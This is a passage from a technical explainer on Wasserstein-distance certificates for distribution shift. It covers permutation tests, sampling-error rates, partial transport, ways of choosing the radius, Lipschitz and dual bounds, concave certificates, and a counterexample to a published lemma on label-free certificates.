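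If P and Q are the same, the original division into old and new is one of many equally likely divisions, so the p-value is 5% or less at most 5% of the time, for any sample size and number of dimensions. The added 1 counts the original division. *Two-Sample Testing with a Graph-Based Total Variation Integral Probability Metric* (2024), which uses the same procedure with another distance, notes that including this 1 preserves the guarantee even though the user tries only a random selection of shuffles.

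In the earlier example, W1 between the five old and five new brightness values is 1.6. Across all 252 ways to divide the ten values into two groups of five, the distance averages 2.9 and is never below 1.6. The p-value is therefore 1, and the samples contain no evidence of a shift. Correcting the distance by subtracting the shuffled average would give −1.3, but a distance cannot be negative. With five values in each group, the p-value can never fall below 2/252, or about 0.8%, because swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged.

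The bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement, is a common alternative to permutation. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) prefers permutation because the bootstrap's error rate is reliable only for large samples and well-behaved limiting distributions. In simulations without any shift, *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (2026) found that permutation tests based on W1 and W2 gave false alarms at close to the intended rate. A bootstrap test based on Sinkhorn's algorithm gave too few false alarms in one design (3.4%) and too many in another (7.5%).

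The test assumes that the outcomes are interchangeable when there is no shift. Radiographs of the same patient resemble each other, so a hospital should shuffle patients rather than images. A small p-value doesn't mean that the shift is large, since big samples can reveal a tiny one. A certificate needs an upper limit on the distance, which a large p-value doesn't provide.

### How fast the error shrinks

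The empirical distribution P̂ gives each of n sampled outcomes probability 1/n. The sampling error, W1(P̂, P), shrinks at a rate that depends on the number of dimensions, d. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace the basic result to Richard Dudley's work in the 1960s. For any distribution with a density, the average error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). If the data lie in a bounded region and d is above 2, it also shrinks at least that fast.

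Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, extend the upper bound to unbounded data and low dimensions:

| Dimensions | Average error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 2 | n^(−1/2), times at most log n | Slightly more than 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |
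| 20 | n^(−1/20) | 1,048,576 times |

These rates hold only if extreme values are rare enough. The average of |X|^q must be finite for some q above 2 in one or two dimensions, and for some q above d/(d − 1) in higher dimensions. Otherwise the tails determine the rate. Fournier and Guillin give examples in which the average is finite only for q below 1.5, and the error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3) even in one dimension.

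The rate is slow because the samples leave much of the space empty. If we divide a 20-dimensional cube into n equal cells and draw n points uniformly from it, about 37% of the cells stay empty on average. Much of the probability in those cells has to move a distance comparable to a cell's width, which is n^(−1/20) of the cube's width. Weed and Bach prove that the same limit applies to any n points, wherever they are placed.

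For the l1 cost and a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, we can calculate a lower bound on W1(P̂, P) directly. The points within l1 distance r of a given sample point fill a volume of at most (2r)^20/20!, so when r is small, most of the cube is farther than r from all n sample points. Averaging the distance to the nearest sample point gives a W1(P̂, P) of at least 2.80 for 1,000 points, 1.98 for a million and 0.99 for a trillion. A real shift that raises every coordinate by 0.1 has a W1 of 2, so two samples of a million points from the same distribution are, on average, at least about as far apart as the true distributions before and after this shift.

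Averaging repeated estimates doesn't help, because the error is almost entirely bias. Replacing one of n sample points changes W1(P̂, P) by at most D/n, where D is the largest distance between two points in the space. In the cube D is 20, so with a million sample points the standard deviation of W1(P̂, P) is at most 0.01, and nearly every sample gives about the same error.

### Reducing the error, and the price

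Real data often have fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. A radiograph has 102,400 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a chest. Weed and Bach prove that the rate at which the error shrinks depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. If the data lie on a smooth four-dimensional surface, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times the data.

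The faster rate also applies to data that lie only near such a surface. If the largest possible distance is 1 and every point is within 0.01 of a suitable four-dimensional set, it holds up to about 1.2 million samples. Tight clusters give an even faster rate. For data in m balls of radius Δ, Weed and Bach bound the average error by 12√(m/n) as long as n is at most m/(2Δ)². With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this covers samples of up to 25,000, but the constant 12 makes the bound weak. Even at 25,000 samples it is 0.24, when the largest possible distance is 1. The user also has to justify the assumed dimension or clusters, and a new scanner could add noise that moves the shifted data off the surface.

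Projection replaces the data with a few features or, for sliced distances, with one-dimensional projections. For one feature, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2). But a projection that doesn't stretch distances gives only a lower bound on W1, so it can reveal a shift but can't rule out a larger one in the discarded directions. This limitation doesn't matter if the loss depends only on the retained features, since the discarded directions can't affect it.

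Smoothing adds independent noise to both distributions before comparing them. With Gaussian noise of a fixed size and data without heavy tails, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension, though the constant can grow exponentially with the dimension. The noise also hides fine differences. In 20 dimensions, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate moves a point by an average l1 distance of 1.6. The original W1 can therefore exceed the smoothed distance by up to 3.2, which is more than the shift of 2 in the cube example.

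### Outliers

More data can't remove errors caused by corrupted records. Suppose a software fault moves 1% of the records in one sample by a distance of 1,000 each. The W1 distance between the original and corrupted samples is then at most 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so by the triangle inequality the fault can change the measured W1 by up to 10. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2024) starts from the problem that any fixed share of corrupted data, however small, can make the distance arbitrarily large.

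Their remedy is partial transport, which leaves a share α of the probability on each side unmatched and moves the rest at the lowest possible transport cost. For the brightness values with α = 0.2, the optimal plan leaves out the old value 10 and the new value 15. The remaining four pairs have distances of 1, 0, 1 and 1, each with weight 1/5, so the transport cost falls from 1.6 to 0.6. Nietert and colleagues prove that this equals the smallest W1 achievable by first changing a share α of one sample arbitrarily. In the dual problem, partial transport subtracts 2α times the largest absolute value of the function h from the objective, so very large values of h at a few distant points can no longer increase the result much.

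They also use partial transport to estimate the clean distribution. The estimator takes a family of distributions that should contain the clean one and picks the member closest to the corrupted sample in partial transport distance. They show that its error is the best possible in many settings. However, the user has to know an upper limit on the share of corrupted data and choose the family, usually by assuming something about the distribution's tails.

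Partial transport also can't distinguish a corrupted record from a rare but real case. Its value is zero whenever the total variation between the distributions is at most α. Edema appeared in 2.2% of the NIH test radiographs, so with α = 3% the distance would stay at zero however much every edema image changed. A hospital should therefore check the records that the plan leaves out before ignoring them.

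### Choosing the radius from the sampling error

A certificate needs a radius ε, and one approach is to make the ball around P̂ large enough to contain P with a chosen probability. For d of at least 3 and data with sufficiently light tails, Fournier and Guillin prove that the probability of an error of x or more, for x up to 1, is at most C exp(−c n x^d). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives

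ε = (log(C/δ) / (c n))^(1/d).

The formula shows how the radius depends on n, but Fournier and Guillin don't give numerical values for C and c. In one dimension, the standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the gap between the sample's cumulative distribution curve and the true one, does give a usable number. For data in an interval of length R, the radius

ε = R √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

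is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. Blur grades run from 0 to 2, so with 1,000 images and δ = 0.05 the radius is 0.086 grades. In the 20-dimensional cube, the radius would have to be at least 1.98 with a million samples.

This radius allows for sampling error but not for a shift. If Q may be up to s away from P, the ball around P̂ needs a radius of 0.086 + s to contain Q with the same confidence. With a sample from Q, the hospital can also estimate s. Suppose the distance between samples of 1,000 images from each hospital is 0.52 grades. Adding both sampling errors gives an upper limit of 0.52 + 2 × 0.086 = 0.69 on the true distance, with at least 90% confidence.

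### Choosing the radius from past shifts

Past differences between years or places can suggest how large the next shift might be. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) used this approach on Folktables, a collection of datasets from the US census. They trained models on data from California and wanted to guarantee individual fairness, meaning similar predictions for similar people, in other states. They measured the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states and set the radius to the upper quartile, which was 0.15 for predicting employment and 0.4 for predicting health insurance coverage. Distances between survey years were smaller than those between states.

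Their lower bound on the worst-case unfairness closely followed the worst value they observed in any state. The upper bound, which is the certificate, was looser. In a small network, the gap between the bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

A quarter of the pairs of states are farther apart than the upper quartile, so the certificate doesn't cover shifts that large. For a model trained in California, distances from California would be a more direct guide than distances between all pairs. A stricter rule is to use the largest past shift. If past and future shifts are interchangeable, the next one exceeds the largest of k past shifts with probability at most 1/(k + 1), so with 19 past shifts the risk is at most 5%. But a new type of scanner or a changed labelling procedure may cause a shift unlike any in the record.

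### Choosing the radius by judgement or cross-validation

A user may have no past shifts to measure but know what kind of change is a concern. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) studies how to choose sites for a policy experiment when the policy will later apply elsewhere. The researcher names a direction of shift, such as towards poorer schools, and a maximum size. Moving every site by the same vector gives a W1 equal to the vector's length, so the radius is easy to interpret, for example as "up to two standard deviations poorer". Protecting against shifts in one direction is less conservative than protecting against the whole ball, but the guarantee doesn't cover other directions.

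Bouyamourn tested this on data from 75 schools in a Tennessee experiment on class size. When the later schools were three standard deviations more disadvantaged, the robust choice of schools gave an average error of 2.61 test-score points, compared with 8.97 for a method that ignored the shift. With no shift, the robust choice did slightly worse, with an error of 0.40 compared with 0.37. The simulation gave the robust method the correct direction of the shift in advance, as Bouyamourn acknowledges, so it doesn't show how the method would perform with a wrong guess.

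Cross-validation suits a user who wants a robust model rather than a certificate. The user trains models with several radii and keeps the one that performs best on data left out of training. If the left-out data come from the same distribution as the rest, this selects for performance without a shift and tends to favour a small radius. Leaving out a whole hospital or year at a time is a better test. The selected radius is still only a training setting, and there's no reason to expect the next shift to be smaller than it.

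### Choosing the radius as a design requirement

An engineer can also fix the radius in advance and build the rest of the system to keep the shift within it. A hospital might require a classifier to tolerate one image in ten becoming one grade more blurred, which means a radius of 0.1 grades. It could then enforce the limit by rejecting images that are too blurred.

*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for a robot moving among obstacles. (L1 here refers to a control method, not the l1 distance.) The controller guarantees that the distribution of the robot's position and speed stays within a known distance ρ₁ of the planned one. The robot estimates the obstacles' distribution from sensor samples, and a confidence bound like Fournier and Guillin's shows that, with high confidence, the estimate is within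 a distance ρ₂ of the true distribution. The planner uses the radius ρ₁ + ρ₂. The paper uses Wasserstein distances of order 2 or higher, not W1, but the triangle inequality justifies the sum in the same way.

In the experiments, Hakobyan and colleagues started from this certified radius and tuned it to balance caution against performance, which gave values of 0.02 to 0.04. On three of the four paths, the robot failed in none of 100 simulated runs, and on the fourth it failed in one. The same planner without the adaptive controller failed in up to 86 runs. However, the theorem applies only if the tuned radius is at least as large as the certified one.

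### Why a smaller radius can be enough

If the ball contains P, every model's worst-case risk over the ball is at least its expected loss under P. The same guarantee for a single family of models doesn't require the ball to contain P. For each model in the family, the ball only has to contain some distribution under which that model's expected loss is at least as high as under P.

The 20-dimensional cube shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the loss is the sum of the 20 coordinates, which has a standard deviation of 1.29. With a million samples, the average loss on the sample is at most 0.0021 below the true average with 95% probability. Moving the sample's probability by an average l1 distance of 0.0021 can raise the average loss by that much, so a radius of 0.0021 is enough for this loss, although a ball needs a radius of at least 1.98 to contain P.

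Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove a result of this kind for whole families of models, including many neural networks. If the radius exceeds α/√n, for a constant α that they specify, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case risk around the sample is at least the true expected loss for every model in the family simultaneously. The data must lie in a bounded, closed region, the losses must be continuous, and the family must not be too rich. For models with p adjustable parameters, the paper's measure of richness grows like √p, not exponentially with the dimension of the data.

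The constant α can still be large. It depends on the largest loss, the richness of the family and a third quantity related to the geometry of the ball. If all three equal 1, α is about 293 for 95% confidence, and a radius of 0.1 requires about 8.6 million samples. The theorem also covers only expected loss under P, so a guarantee for shifted data needs a larger radius.

### A radius that is too small or too large

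If the radius is too small, the certificate can be correct but not apply to the data that arrive. In the blur example, the expected loss under P is 0.23 and the loss has Lipschitz constant 0.4. With a radius of 0.1 grades, the expected loss can be at most 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.27 anywhere in the ball. But Q is 0.5 grades from P, outside the ball, and the expected loss under Q is 0.34. Claiming that the model is "certified against distribution shift" without stating the radius would mislead the new hospital.

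If the radius is too large, the certificate becomes useless. Making every radiograph badly blurred has a transport cost of 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 grades. With a radius of 1.3 or more, the worst-case risk is 0.6, the model's highest possible loss on any image, and the hospital knew that limit without a certificate. Le and Malick call the smallest such transport cost over a family of models the critical radius. Once the radius reaches it, the worst-case risk of at least one model in the family equals that model's maximum loss.

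Training with a large radius can also make the model less accurate. When Wicker and colleagues extended their fairness training from individual data points to a Wasserstein ball, using their strictest method, accuracy at predicting income fell from 77.1% to 72.5%.

A developer who doesn't know where the model will be used can instead start from the highest acceptable loss and work back to a radius. If the hospital can accept an expected loss of 0.30, the same bound allows a radius of (0.30 − 0.23)/0.4 = 0.175 grades. Each new hospital can then check whether its own shift is likely to be smaller than that.

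## Bounding average loss over every distribution in the ball

The hospital in the blur example used a single inequality to find its radius of 0.175 grades. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L under the ground cost, its average under any distribution in the ball of radius ε around P is at most Lε higher than its average under P. To prove this, let ℓ be the loss, Q any distribution in the ball and π an optimal coupling of P and Q.

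1. The rise in average loss, E_Q ℓ − E_P ℓ, equals ∫ [ℓ(y) − ℓ(x)] dπ(x, y), because the starting points x have distribution P and the destinations y have distribution Q.
2. This is at most ∫ L · d(x, y) dπ(x, y), because the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance.
3. That integral equals L · W1(P, Q), because π is a cheapest coupling.
4. Q lies in the ball, so W1(P, Q) ≤ ε and the rise is at most Lε.

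*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) states this bound for a ball around a finite sample and derives it from a result in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015). They use "certificate" for an upper limit on future loss computable from data, and "reliability" for the probability that the limit holds.

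The bound depends on P only through the average loss, which is easy to estimate. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 images not used in training. The loss lies between 0.1 and 0.6, so by Hoeffding's inequality the expected loss is at most 0.019 above the test average, with 95% confidence. At a radius of 0.1 grades, the certificate is the test average plus 0.019 for sampling error and 0.04 for the shift.

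Step 2 can use the loss's steepest rate of change from the data points instead of a Lipschitz constant for the whole space, as *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) points out. If all the hospital's images were sharp, the steepest rise from any of them would be 0.5 over two grades, so the constant would be 0.25 instead of 0.4.

The loss may also have small jumps. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) shows that if ℓ changes by at most L · d(x, y) + M between any two points, its average changes by at most Lε + M. For example, rounding each loss to the nearest 0.05 creates jumps but adds only 0.05 to the bound. For the zero-one loss, which counts errors, M would have to be 1 and the bound would be useless.

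### A linear predictor

Consider a model that predicts a number from three inputs as 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The loss is the absolute error, and the ground cost is label-preserving, so only the inputs can move. If the inputs change by a, b and c, the prediction changes by 2a − b + 0.5c. The loss therefore changes by at most 2|a| + |b| + 0.5|c|, which is at most 2(|a| + |b| + |c|). Under the l1 cost, L is the largest absolute weight, 2. The other norms give different constants:

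| Norm in the ground cost | L | Largest rise at ε = 0.1 | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | Largest absolute weight, 2 | 0.2 | Move only the first input |
| l2 | Euclidean length of the weights, 2.29 | 0.229 | Move all three in proportion to their weights |
| Maximum norm | Sum of absolute weights, 3.5 | 0.35 | Move all three by the same amount |

At the same radius, the l2 and maximum-norm balls contain every distribution in the l1 ball and others too. Bounds over these balls therefore guarantee more, so their larger constants don't make the two norms worse choices.

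All three bounds are exact if the inputs can take any value. If the model predicts 2 for an example whose label is 1.5, raising the first input by 0.1 raises the prediction to 2.2 and the error from 0.5 to 0.7. Where the prediction is too low, lowering the first input by 0.1 also adds 0.2 to the error. Shifting every example this way stays within an l1 radius of 0.1 and raises the average error by exactly 0.2.

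For a linear model with absolute error and l1 cost, the worst-case risk is the average error plus ε times the largest absolute weight. Training a model to minimize this risk is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, a standard technique called regularization. If the cost is the maximum norm instead, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso method. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes such equivalences as one explanation for why regularization works well in practice.

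### The exact worst-case risk and the price of movement

For most losses, Lε is only an upper limit on the rise. The exact worst-case risk has a dual formula with a single unknown:

sup { E_Q ℓ : W1(P, Q) ≤ ε } = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_P φ_λ(X) },

where φ_λ(x) = sup_y [ℓ(y) − λ d(x, y)].

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of distance moved. Imagine an opponent who moves each example x to the point y where the loss, minus λ times the distance from x to y, is highest. That highest value is φ_λ(x). When λ is large, most examples stay where they are, and when it is zero, they all move to the point with the highest loss.

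Every price gives a valid certificate. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove this by taking any coupling π of P and Q with a transport cost of at most ε:

E_Q ℓ = ∫ [ℓ(y) − λ d(x, y)] dπ(x, y) + λ ∫ d(x, y) dπ(x, y) ≤ E_P φ_λ(X) + λε.

The expression in square brackets is never larger than φ_λ(x), and the last integral is never larger than ε. When λ = L, moving a point raises the loss by at most λ times the distance moved, so φ_λ = ℓ and the formula gives the Lipschitz bound. When λ = 0, the formula gives the highest possible loss. A user can try a few values of λ between 0 and L and keep the lowest result without finding the exact minimum.

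Strong duality means that the bound at the best penalty equals the worst-case risk. In the blur example, the losses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for grades 0, 1 and 2, which have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Moving a slightly blurred image to grade 2 adds 0.4 to the loss for one grade of movement, so it is worthwhile for the opponent when the penalty per grade is below 0.4. Moving a sharp image to grade 2 adds 0.5 for two grades, so it is worthwhile only below 0.25. The opponent's best choice changes only at these two penalties, so the best penalty is one of them or zero, and the worst-case risk is the smallest of 0.23 + 0.4ε, 0.275 + 0.25ε and 0.6.

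| Radius in grades | Best price | Worst-case risk | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

At a radius of 0.5, the opponent first moves all the slightly blurred images to grade 2, which uses 0.3 of the budget. The opponent then uses the remaining 0.2 to move a tenth of all images from grade 0 to grade 2. The average loss is then 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, which matches the dual formula. The shifted distribution in the original example, also 0.5 grades from P, has an expected loss of 0.34.

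The optimal dual multiplier is the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the radius grows. Blanchet and Murthy show that if this multiplier is positive, any worst-case plan has a transport cost equal to the radius. If it is zero, the radius is large enough to move all the probability mass to the highest loss, which here takes 1.3 grades. The exact dual formula can also justify a larger radius than the Lipschitz bound for the same acceptable loss. If a hospital can accept an expected loss of 0.45, the Lipschitz bound gives a radius of 0.55 grades and the dual formula gives 0.70.

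Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed how to compute the worst-case risk exactly for a ball around a finite sample. If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the worst-case risk is the optimal value of a finite convex program. With l1 or maximum-norm cost and a loss made of linear pieces, this becomes a linear program. Two papers that appeared within days of each other, one by Blanchet and Murthy and one by Gao and Kleywegt, then proved duality for much more general distributions and losses. The loss must be upper semicontinuous, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points.

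Gao and Kleywegt also show that, for n equally weighted data points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most n + 1 points. It keeps all but one of the data points whole, either moving them or leaving them in place, and splits the remaining one between at most two destinations. A user can check whether these destinations are realistic. If the worst-case distribution consists of images that no scanner could produce, the certificate is still valid but may be far too cautious.

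### When the Lipschitz bound is exact

Gao and Kleywegt's growth rate κ gives a simple test. It is the limit, as y moves far away from a fixed point x₀, of the largest values of

[ℓ(y) − ℓ(x₀)] / d(y, x₀).

If the penalty per unit of distance is below κ, moving an example ever farther away increases its loss minus the penalty without limit, so the best penalty can't be below κ. If κ = L, the best penalty is therefore L, and the Lipschitz bound is exact for every radius and every P. The linear predictor satisfies this condition because its error keeps growing at a rate of 2 however far the first input moves.

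If κ is infinite, as it is for squared error, the worst-case risk is infinite at any positive radius. Suppose the linear predictor gets an example exactly right, and a share s of that example's probability then moves by 0.1/s along the first input. The transport cost is always 0.1, but the average squared error is s × (0.2/s)² = 0.04/s, which grows without limit as s shrinks. A certificate for squared error therefore requires limiting the range of the inputs or using W2.

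On a bounded space, as in the blur example, κ is zero by convention, so this test can't show that the bound is exact. The bound may still be exact at small radii if enough of the data can move along the steepest part of the loss. In the blur example, it is exact for radii up to 0.3 grades, because three images in ten are at grade 1, where the steepest step begins.

A worst-case distribution may not exist even when the worst-case risk is finite. Suppose P puts all its probability on 0 and the loss is x²/(1 + |x|), whose slope approaches 1 but never reaches it. Moving probability 0.1/n from 0 to n has a transport cost of 0.1 and gives an average loss of 0.1 × n/(n + 1), which approaches 0.1 as n grows. The worst-case risk at radius 0.1 is therefore 0.1, but no distribution in the ball attains it.

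### Why the bound is useless for most deep networks

A deep network applies several functions, called layers, one after another. If each layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, two layers stretch them by at most 9, three by at most 27, and six by at most 729. Suppose the network has three such layers and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of output. The certificate for a radius of 0.1 then guarantees only that the average loss rises by at most 2.7, which is useless if the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

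The product can exceed the network's true constant because one layer may shrink the directions that another stretches. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 1/3, the second by 1/3 and 3, and the third by 3 and 1/3. Each layer has constant 3, but together they multiply the inputs by 3 and 1/3, so the network's constant is 3, while the product is 27.

Even the true Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it is the function's steepest rate of change anywhere. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, gives the example of three functions commonly used in neural networks: four times the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). All three have Lipschitz constant 1, but when the input rises from 0 to 10, four times the sigmoid rises by about 2, the hyperbolic tangent by about 1 and the ReLU by 10.

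A common alternative replaces L with the size of the loss's gradient at the data points. This is often much smaller, but Chu notes that the result is an approximation for very small radii, not an upper bound. For example, if the gradient is zero at every data point, the predicted rise is zero, even if the loss rises steeply just beyond the data. A later approach adds noise to the inputs, so the network does not need to be Lipschitz.

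### Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi's penalized certificate

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the dual formula practical for some neural networks by fixing the penalty γ on transport in advance. They usually use squared distance as the ground cost. For each training example, the method keeps the label fixed and searches for the input that maximizes the loss minus γ times the squared distance moved. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss at that input. Training this way took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

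Squaring the distance makes the search manageable. A loss that curves upwards in some places can have several local maxima. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, subtracting the penalty leaves a function that curves downwards everywhere, so gradient ascent leads to its only maximum. An unsquared distance has no curvature along a straight line away from the starting point, so it can't cancel an upward curve in the loss. ReLU networks aren't smooth, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding their worst inputs is NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. They therefore recommend smooth alternatives.

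As a one-dimensional example, let the loss be x², put all the data at x = 1 and set γ = 2. The function z² − 2(z − 1)² reaches its maximum of 2 at z = 2, so the certificate is 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the limit on the average squared distance. The true worst-case risk is (1 + √ρ)².

| ρ | True worst-case risk | Certificate with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

The certificate is exact at ρ = 1, the squared distance from the data point to its worst input. It is still valid at other values of ρ, but looser. When the penalty is 1 or less, the maximization has no finite answer. A low penalty corresponds to a large radius, so the method can only handle small to moderate shifts when the loss curves upwards.

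On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the trained network was at least 99% accurate on normal test images. The method did as well as or better than the other training methods tested against small attacks, but worse against large ones. The plotted certificate was above the measured worst-case loss, as an upper bound should be, and on a separate synthetic dataset it was almost exact near the radius that training had achieved.

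These plots leave out the certificate's allowance for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical use. At the chosen γ, the penalized loss curved downwards for 98% of the MNIST training images. For the other 2%, the search could stop at a local maximum, which would make the certificate too low.

A certificate for squared distance doesn't cover the W1 ball of the same radius. If no two inputs are more than D apart, W2² is at most D × W1, so a certificate with ρ = Dε covers a W1 ball of radius ε. MNIST images have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so D is 28 in Euclidean distance, and ρ = 2.8 covers a W1 ball of radius 0.1.

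Finding the worst inputs is still the main difficulty. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth average over random nearby inputs that gives the most weight to the worst ones. This makes training possible for problems such as planning traffic flows. But the smoothed value can't exceed the true maximum, so it isn't a certificate without a correction.

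### Concave certificates

Chu's approach bounds the rise in loss with a curve instead of a single slope. For each distance t, let Δ(t) be the largest rise in loss from moving any data point by at most t. The certificate uses C, the lowest curve that lies on or above Δ and is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as t grows. The average loss then rises by at most C(ε) anywhere in the W1 ball of radius ε.

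The proof starts from the same coupling as the Lipschitz bound. For each pair (x, y), moving from x to y raises the loss by at most Δ(d(x, y)), which is at most C(d(x, y)). Because C is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of C(d(x, y)) over all pairs by C of the average distance, which is at most C(ε). The Lipschitz bound uses the straight line Lt in place of C.

The curve can be far below that line. Suppose a network's loss is 0.1 everywhere within a distance of 1 of its data, then rises at a rate of 27 until it reaches 1. At a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz bound allows a rise of 2.7. But an example must move 1.033 to gain 0.9 in loss, so C starts with a slope of 0.9/1.033 = 0.87 and the certified rise is 0.087. Most of this improvement arises because changes in loss are measured from the data points. A Lipschitz constant measured this way would also be 0.87, and C improves on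 it only at radii above 1.033, where the curve is flat.

The method also works for losses with no finite Lipschitz constant. If the linear predictor's loss were the square root of its absolute error, moving an example by an l1 distance of t could raise the loss by at most √(2t). This bound is already concave in t, so the certified rise at ε = 0.1 is √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45.

Chu describes the bound as tight. It is exact when every data point has the same curve, but it can exaggerate the risk when the curves differ, because it uses the highest curve for every point. In the blur example at a radius of 0.5 grades, the concave certificate is 0.43, the same as the Lipschitz bound, while the exact worst-case risk is 0.40. The certificate is too high because it allows for further increases in loss on the badly blurred images, which already have the highest loss. Chu's theorem also gives a lower bound,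 here 0.353, by dividing the budget equally among the data points.

Calculating Δ exactly for a deep network requires finding the worst input near each data point, which is the same hard problem as before. Chu instead uses an upper estimate called the adversarial score, which combines estimates for each layer and covers modern components such as attention. In a regression experiment on real data, the adversarial score gave tighter certificates than the Lipschitz and gradient methods.

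### A bound that overlooks the labels

When applying any of these certificates, it matters whether only the inputs shift or the labelling rule changes too. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that needs no labels for the new data, because it measures W1 between the inputs alone and assumes that the labelling rule stays fixed. The paper concludes that the expected loss rises by at most ε · L_ℓ · L_f if the prediction f has Lipschitz constant L_f and the loss changes by at most L_ℓ per unit change in the prediction.

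This is false, as a small example shows. Let the input x be 0 or 1, let the label equal x, and let the model always predict 0, with absolute error as the loss. Under P, both inputs are equally common, so the expected loss is 0.5. Under Q, every input is 1, so the expected loss is 1. The labelling rule is the same in both cases, and the W1 distance between the input distributions is 0.5. A constant prediction has L_f = 0, so the certificate allows no increase in expected loss.

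The mistake is in Lemma 3.8 of the version dated 6 February 2026. The lemma concerns g(x), the expected loss at input x averaged over the labels that occur there. Its proof compares g(x) with g(x′) but uses the labels that occur at x for both. The correct difference has two parts:

g(x) − g(x′) = E[ℓ(f(x), Y) − ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x] + { E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x] − E[ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x′] }.

The first part is the effect of changing the prediction while the labels stay the same, and L_ℓ · L_f limits its size. The second part, which the proof omits, is the effect of changing the labels while the prediction stays the same, and it accounts for the whole rise in the example. The paper's main theorem on distribution shift relies on the lemma, as does the theorem's version for additive models, whose predictions are sums of functions of single inputs.

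Gokavarapu and colleagues warn that the certificate fails when the labelling rule changes, and give an example in which every label switches from 0 to 1. But the constant predictor fails even when the rule stays the same.

The same problem could arise in medicine. In the earlier invented example, a visual sign appears in about 6% of NIH radiographs, and the probability of edema is 21% with the sign and 1% without it. A model that always reports "no edema" is wrong 2.2% of the time. If the sign appeared in 30% of radiographs and the labelling rule stayed the same, the error rate would rise to about 7%, but the faulty certificate would still guarantee an error rate of at most 2.2%.

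### Two ways to repair the bound

One fix is to transport inputs and labels together, so that the ball contains their joint distributions. The linear predictor and Sinha and colleagues' method both do this with a label-preserving cost. In the constant-predictor example, half the labels are 1 under P and all are 1 under Q, so the label-preserving distance between P and Q is infinite and the certificate does not cover Q.

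Le and Malick also consider the earlier alternative of a finite cost c for changing a label, which puts Q at a finite distance. Half the examples must then move from input 0 and label 0 to input 1 and label 1, at a cost of 1 + c each, so W1 is 0.5(1 + c). The loss changes by 1 when a label switches, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/c. The bound on the expected loss is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 with c = 1, and 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 with c = 10. Both bounds are valid, since the true value is 1.

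In one of their worked examples, Gokavarapu and colleagues keep each input's old label when the input moves, so the inequality holds for the resulting distribution. In the constant-predictor example, however, that distribution has inputs of 1 that still have the label 0. Its expected loss is 0.5, but the expected loss on the real new data, where every input of 1 has the label 1, is 1.

The other repair keeps the distance between inputs and adds a limit on how quickly the labels vary. Suppose the label is binary, its probability changes by at most K per unit of input distance, and switching the label changes the loss by at most J. The missing part of the difference is then at most J · K per unit of distance, and the corrected certificate is

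E_Q ℓ ≤ E_P ℓ + ε(L_ℓ · L_f + J · K).

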